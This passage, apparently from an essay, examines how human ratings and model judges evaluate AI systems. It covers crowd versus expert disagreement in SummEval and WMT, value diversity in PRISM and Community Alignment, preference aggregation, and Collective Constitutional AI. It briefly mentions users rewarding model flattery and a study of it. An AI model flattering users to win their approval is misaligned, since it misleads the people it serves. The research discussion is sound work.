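| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. From the smallest judge model to the largest, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

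A standard formula estimates how reliable the average of k raters is from the correlation R₁ between two single raters:

R_k = k · R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) · R₁)

For coherence, R₁ was 0.49 among the crowdworkers, so the average of five has a reliability of 0.83, meaning that it should correlate at about 0.83 with the average of another five recruited in the same way. The three experts' average has a reliability of 0.79. A judge that perfectly captured the crowdworkers' shared judgement could correlate at √0.83, or 0.91, with their average, so random disagreement among them cannot explain a correlation of 0.03. A developer who checked only whether raters agreed within each panel would have accepted either one.

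Narayanan then calculated how much of the variation in each set of scores came from differences between systems and how much from differences between articles. If every summary of one article scores 4 and every summary of another scores 2, all the variation comes from the articles, and the scores can't be used to tell which system is better.

| Source of the scores | Variation between systems | Variation between articles |
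|---|---|---|
| Experts | 18–34% | 5–23% |
| Crowdworkers | 0.6–1.2% | 11–16% |
| Largest judge | 32–45% | 13–18% |
| Expected by chance | 0.9% | 6.2% |

The crowd's ratings did not distinguish between the 16 systems, although ranking systems is the main purpose of such a collection. The ratings varied by article, perhaps because some stories were more interesting or easier to follow. But articles account for at most 16% of the variation, so most of what the crowdworkers agreed on remains unexplained. Narayanan ruled out summary length as an explanation, and also the possibility that the crowdworkers were rating overall quality instead of the four separate criteria.

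The procedure could be the cause. After the first round, the experts reviewed scores that were far apart and could see what the others had given. This raised their agreement from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The crowdworkers' agreement was 0.49, slightly higher than the experts' first-round figure, but they had no second round. Narayanan therefore warns against reading the result as evidence that crowdworkers are unskilled, and does not claim that the experts were right.

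A clerical error could also produce this pattern. If someone had mixed up the crowd's ratings among the 16 summaries of each article, the crowdworkers would still appear to agree and the articles would still differ, but the differences between systems would vanish. Narayanan checked the data by recalculating each panel's internal agreement, which would not reveal such a mix-up because the agreement would stay the same. I found no direct evidence of this error, but the possibility is a reason to want a second dataset. Of the 13 collections Narayanan examined, only this one was suitable for comparing two panels on individual texts. The study also used only one family of models and one prompt template.

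In other cases the crowd is less accurate. *LongEval* (2023) describes a test in which raters had to say whether a summary contained a planted error. Mechanical Turk workers were right 62% of the time, and freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. The Mechanical Turk workers also agreed poorly with one another (their kappa was 0.15, against 0.71 for the freelancers), so an ordinary agreement check would have exposed the problem.

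### The precedent in translation

Researchers at Google had found a similar split five years earlier. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators re-examined translations from WMT's 2020 contest, marking each error and its severity. The usual penalty was five points for a major error and one point for a minor error.

For Chinese to English, WMT had used crowdworkers who compared each translation with a reference, and their ranking of the systems correlated negatively with the professionals'. For English to German, WMT had used researchers and translators, and the correlation was low. Linguists had produced one of the German translations by paraphrasing an existing one as much as they could. WMT's raters ranked it last of ten, while the professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation.

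The two groups had followed different procedures, so Freitag and colleagues also had crowdworkers and professionals use the same scale from 0 to 6. Unlike the crowdworkers, the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both languages. This is better evidence than SummEval's that the choice of raters itself matters, although the professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowdworkers one. Most automatic metrics agreed more closely with the professionals' ranking of the systems than the WMT human ratings did, so a developer who had judged those metrics by the WMT ratings would have underrated them.

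### People who want different things

Professional translators can settle whether a sentence is mistranslated, but many questions that people ask chat assistants have no single correct answer, and raters disagree because they want different things.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied these differences in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who first described how an AI model should behave and then talked to models about subjects they chose, including controversial ones. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

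Most participants wanted answers to be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided about whether a model should reflect their values, which they rated 54 on average. The ranking of the models also depended on who was asked. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because rankings from samples of 100 people varied a great deal.

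The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone in the United States. When the group was 100 white participants rather than a representative 100, the population as a whole was on average at least as satisfied, but non-white participants were worse off. No model suited a majority, since even the most popular one, shown beside three others picked at random, would be a person's first choice only 45% of the time.

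Meta's Community Alignment project, whose data Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to study flattery, began with a larger survey. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes this survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests with four answers apiece. For most requests, two answers expressed opposite values (such as religious tradition and secular reasoning), a third was balanced, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

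In every country, people's choices ranged widely across these values. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular reasoning and individual self-expression, and they matched the preferences of only 41% of participants. The true share may be higher, because the main analysis left out cases where people had chosen the ordinary Llama answer. The model judge that classified the models' answers was 80% to 91% accurate on examples the researchers had labelled.

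Such similar answers make preferences hard to learn. If all four candidates are secular, a religious reader cannot show a preference for another kind of answer by choosing among them. Sets of four answers from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%. They then trained models to favour particular values, using a model judge to choose the preferred answers. Training on ordinary sets barely changed the models, but models trained on the diverse sets usually beat the originals in 70% to 90% of comparisons. The project's final collection uses diverse sets and contains 233,319 human comparisons from 3,603 annotators.

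### An average that no group ranks first

Even with good candidates and a representative panel, someone has to combine the ratings. Suppose that three groups of equal size rate four answers to a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss" (the scores are invented):

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort from religious faith | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Practical steps for the coming weeks | 3 | 10 | 4 | 5.7 |
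| A question about the person who died | 2 | 4 | 10 | 5.3 |
| General sympathy | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

General sympathy has the highest average, although no group ranks it first. It may be a fair compromise if everyone must receive the same answer. But a model trained on the average would learn to give general sympathy to everyone, even when it could tell which answer a particular user would prefer.

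The result also depends on who the raters are. If Group 1 supplied 80% of them, the religious answer would average 8.5 and win, even though the other two groups rate it 3 and 2. Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. If every group gave general sympathy 5 instead of 7, its average would fall below the practical answer's, but it would still be everyone's second choice and would still win a count that gives points for rank. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the standard way of training on pooled comparisons is equivalent to such a count.

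One remedy is to tailor the model to each person. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the PRISM participants returned two years later to compare four models without knowing which was which. They preferred the first answer from the model tuned on their own earlier ratings 31.8% of the time, from the model tuned on everyone's ratings 28.5%, from the untuned model 22.0%, and from the model given only a description of the user 17.7%. Most of the gain over the untuned model therefore came from preferences that people shared. Individual differences could still be large, because the training used PRISM's original answers, which Zhang and colleagues had found too alike to reveal differences in values.

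A judge could instead try to imitate each person. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it rank the four models on that person's behalf. Its rankings, averaged over everyone, correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or more. But it picked the individual's favourite only 40% of the time when it read that person's conversations, and 32% when it held its own conversations. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and people's own ratings matched their stated first choice 69% of the time. A developer could use such a judge to estimate which model is most popular, but not to predict which one a particular person prefers.

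### Preferences as evidence of values

Researchers who rely on preferences believe that people's choices are the best available evidence of what they value. A choice shows what someone wants without requiring a theory of what is good, and a reward model can learn from thousands of such choices.

For combining the preferences of many people, this position has a mathematical argument, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each person's preferences are consistent enough to represent as a number, or utility, for every outcome x, and that the AI system's are too. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one outcome to another, the system does as well. Given shared beliefs about the facts, the system's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

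U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi argued for equal weights, because someone who did not know which of these people they would be should count each of them equally.

Tan and colleagues object that the choices developers collect are often not the preferences in this formula. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, most may say yes. That answer reflects what they enjoy, not what they think is fair to the copyright holders. Users can also make choices that are bad for them, such as rewarding flattery.

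Defenders can reply that developers should aim for informed preferences, meaning what people would choose if they knew more and had time to reflect. Tan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It helps when people are mistaken about the facts, but not when their values change, for instance under the influence of an addictive product. Some preferences do last. Two years later, 92% of the returning PRISM participants agreed that their 2023 statements about how AI should behave still reflected their views. However, these were considered statements rather than quick choices between two answers.

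An evaluator trained on choices can learn which answers its raters tend to pick. Its judgements also reflect who was on the panel and the limits of the answers they saw. It cannot learn what the raters would have chosen from options nobody offered them, or what they would have thought after acting on the advice.

### Standards that fit the role

Tan and colleagues would instead hold each AI system to the standards appropriate to its job, as people do with doctors and teachers. On their account, a good assistant doesn't claim to be certain what a user wants, and it refuses to harm other people. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. Preferences are still useful as evidence of what these standards require.

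They argue that much existing training already works this way, whatever developers call it. Labellers who judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful and harmless are applying a standard, which may differ from what they would want as users. Even a majority of them can apply it badly. For example, if most labellers don't notice a kind of discrimination, pooling their verdicts will teach a model to ignore it. Tan and colleagues suggest giving more weight in such cases to the people most affected.

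They want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, which raises the obvious worry that people will not agree. They reply that developers can use standards people would accept if they did negotiate, and that where a system hardly affects anyone else, each user or group can run its own. They also expect people to agree on rules more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. This last point is the most convincing, since people with very different values can accept the same rule for different reasons. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is weaker, because someone, often the developer, has to decide what people would have agreed to.

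A model judge can apply such a standard once someone has broken it into specific questions, as the doctors did for HealthBench, but it cannot provide the agreement that would make the standard legitimate.

### Principles written by the public

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Removing duplicates and unusable entries left 275 statements.

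They selected statements by *group-aware consensus*. A program sorted the participants into groups with similar voting patterns, which produced two groups. It then multiplied the estimated shares of each group that agreed with a statement:

consensus = P(agree | group A) · P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. If 98% of A and 70% of B support a statement, it has 89% support overall but a consensus score of only 0.69. A second statement that 86% of each group supports has less support overall but a higher score, 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have become a principle.

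Huang and colleagues trained one model on the resulting constitution and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's constitution emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

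The model's answers to opinion-poll questions were also slightly less like those of Americans at every point on the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for impartiality, so a model that followed their principles could well give answers less like theirs. A developer who judged the model by its match with public opinion would have given it a lower score.

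*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the main objection, that the process is a kind of majority rule. The researchers' answer is the consensus score, which protects a minority that forms a group of its own but gives much less protection to people scattered across both groups. If 10% of each group rejected a principle and everyone else supported it, the score would be 0.81, and the principle would pass.

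The researchers also made many decisions themselves. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, removed others, merged similar ones and reworded them all as instructions for the model. They had no direct measure of whether the finished model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

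An evaluator can apply a public constitution to millions of answers, and anyone can read that constitution. The participants' votes are less useful when principles conflict. The public's constitution asks for the response that is "most friendly" and also for the one that is as objective as possible, but a response to someone who proudly shares a bad business plan may not be able to be both. Because participants voted on each statement separately, their votes do not show which principle they would put first. Huang and colleagues left that decision to the model.
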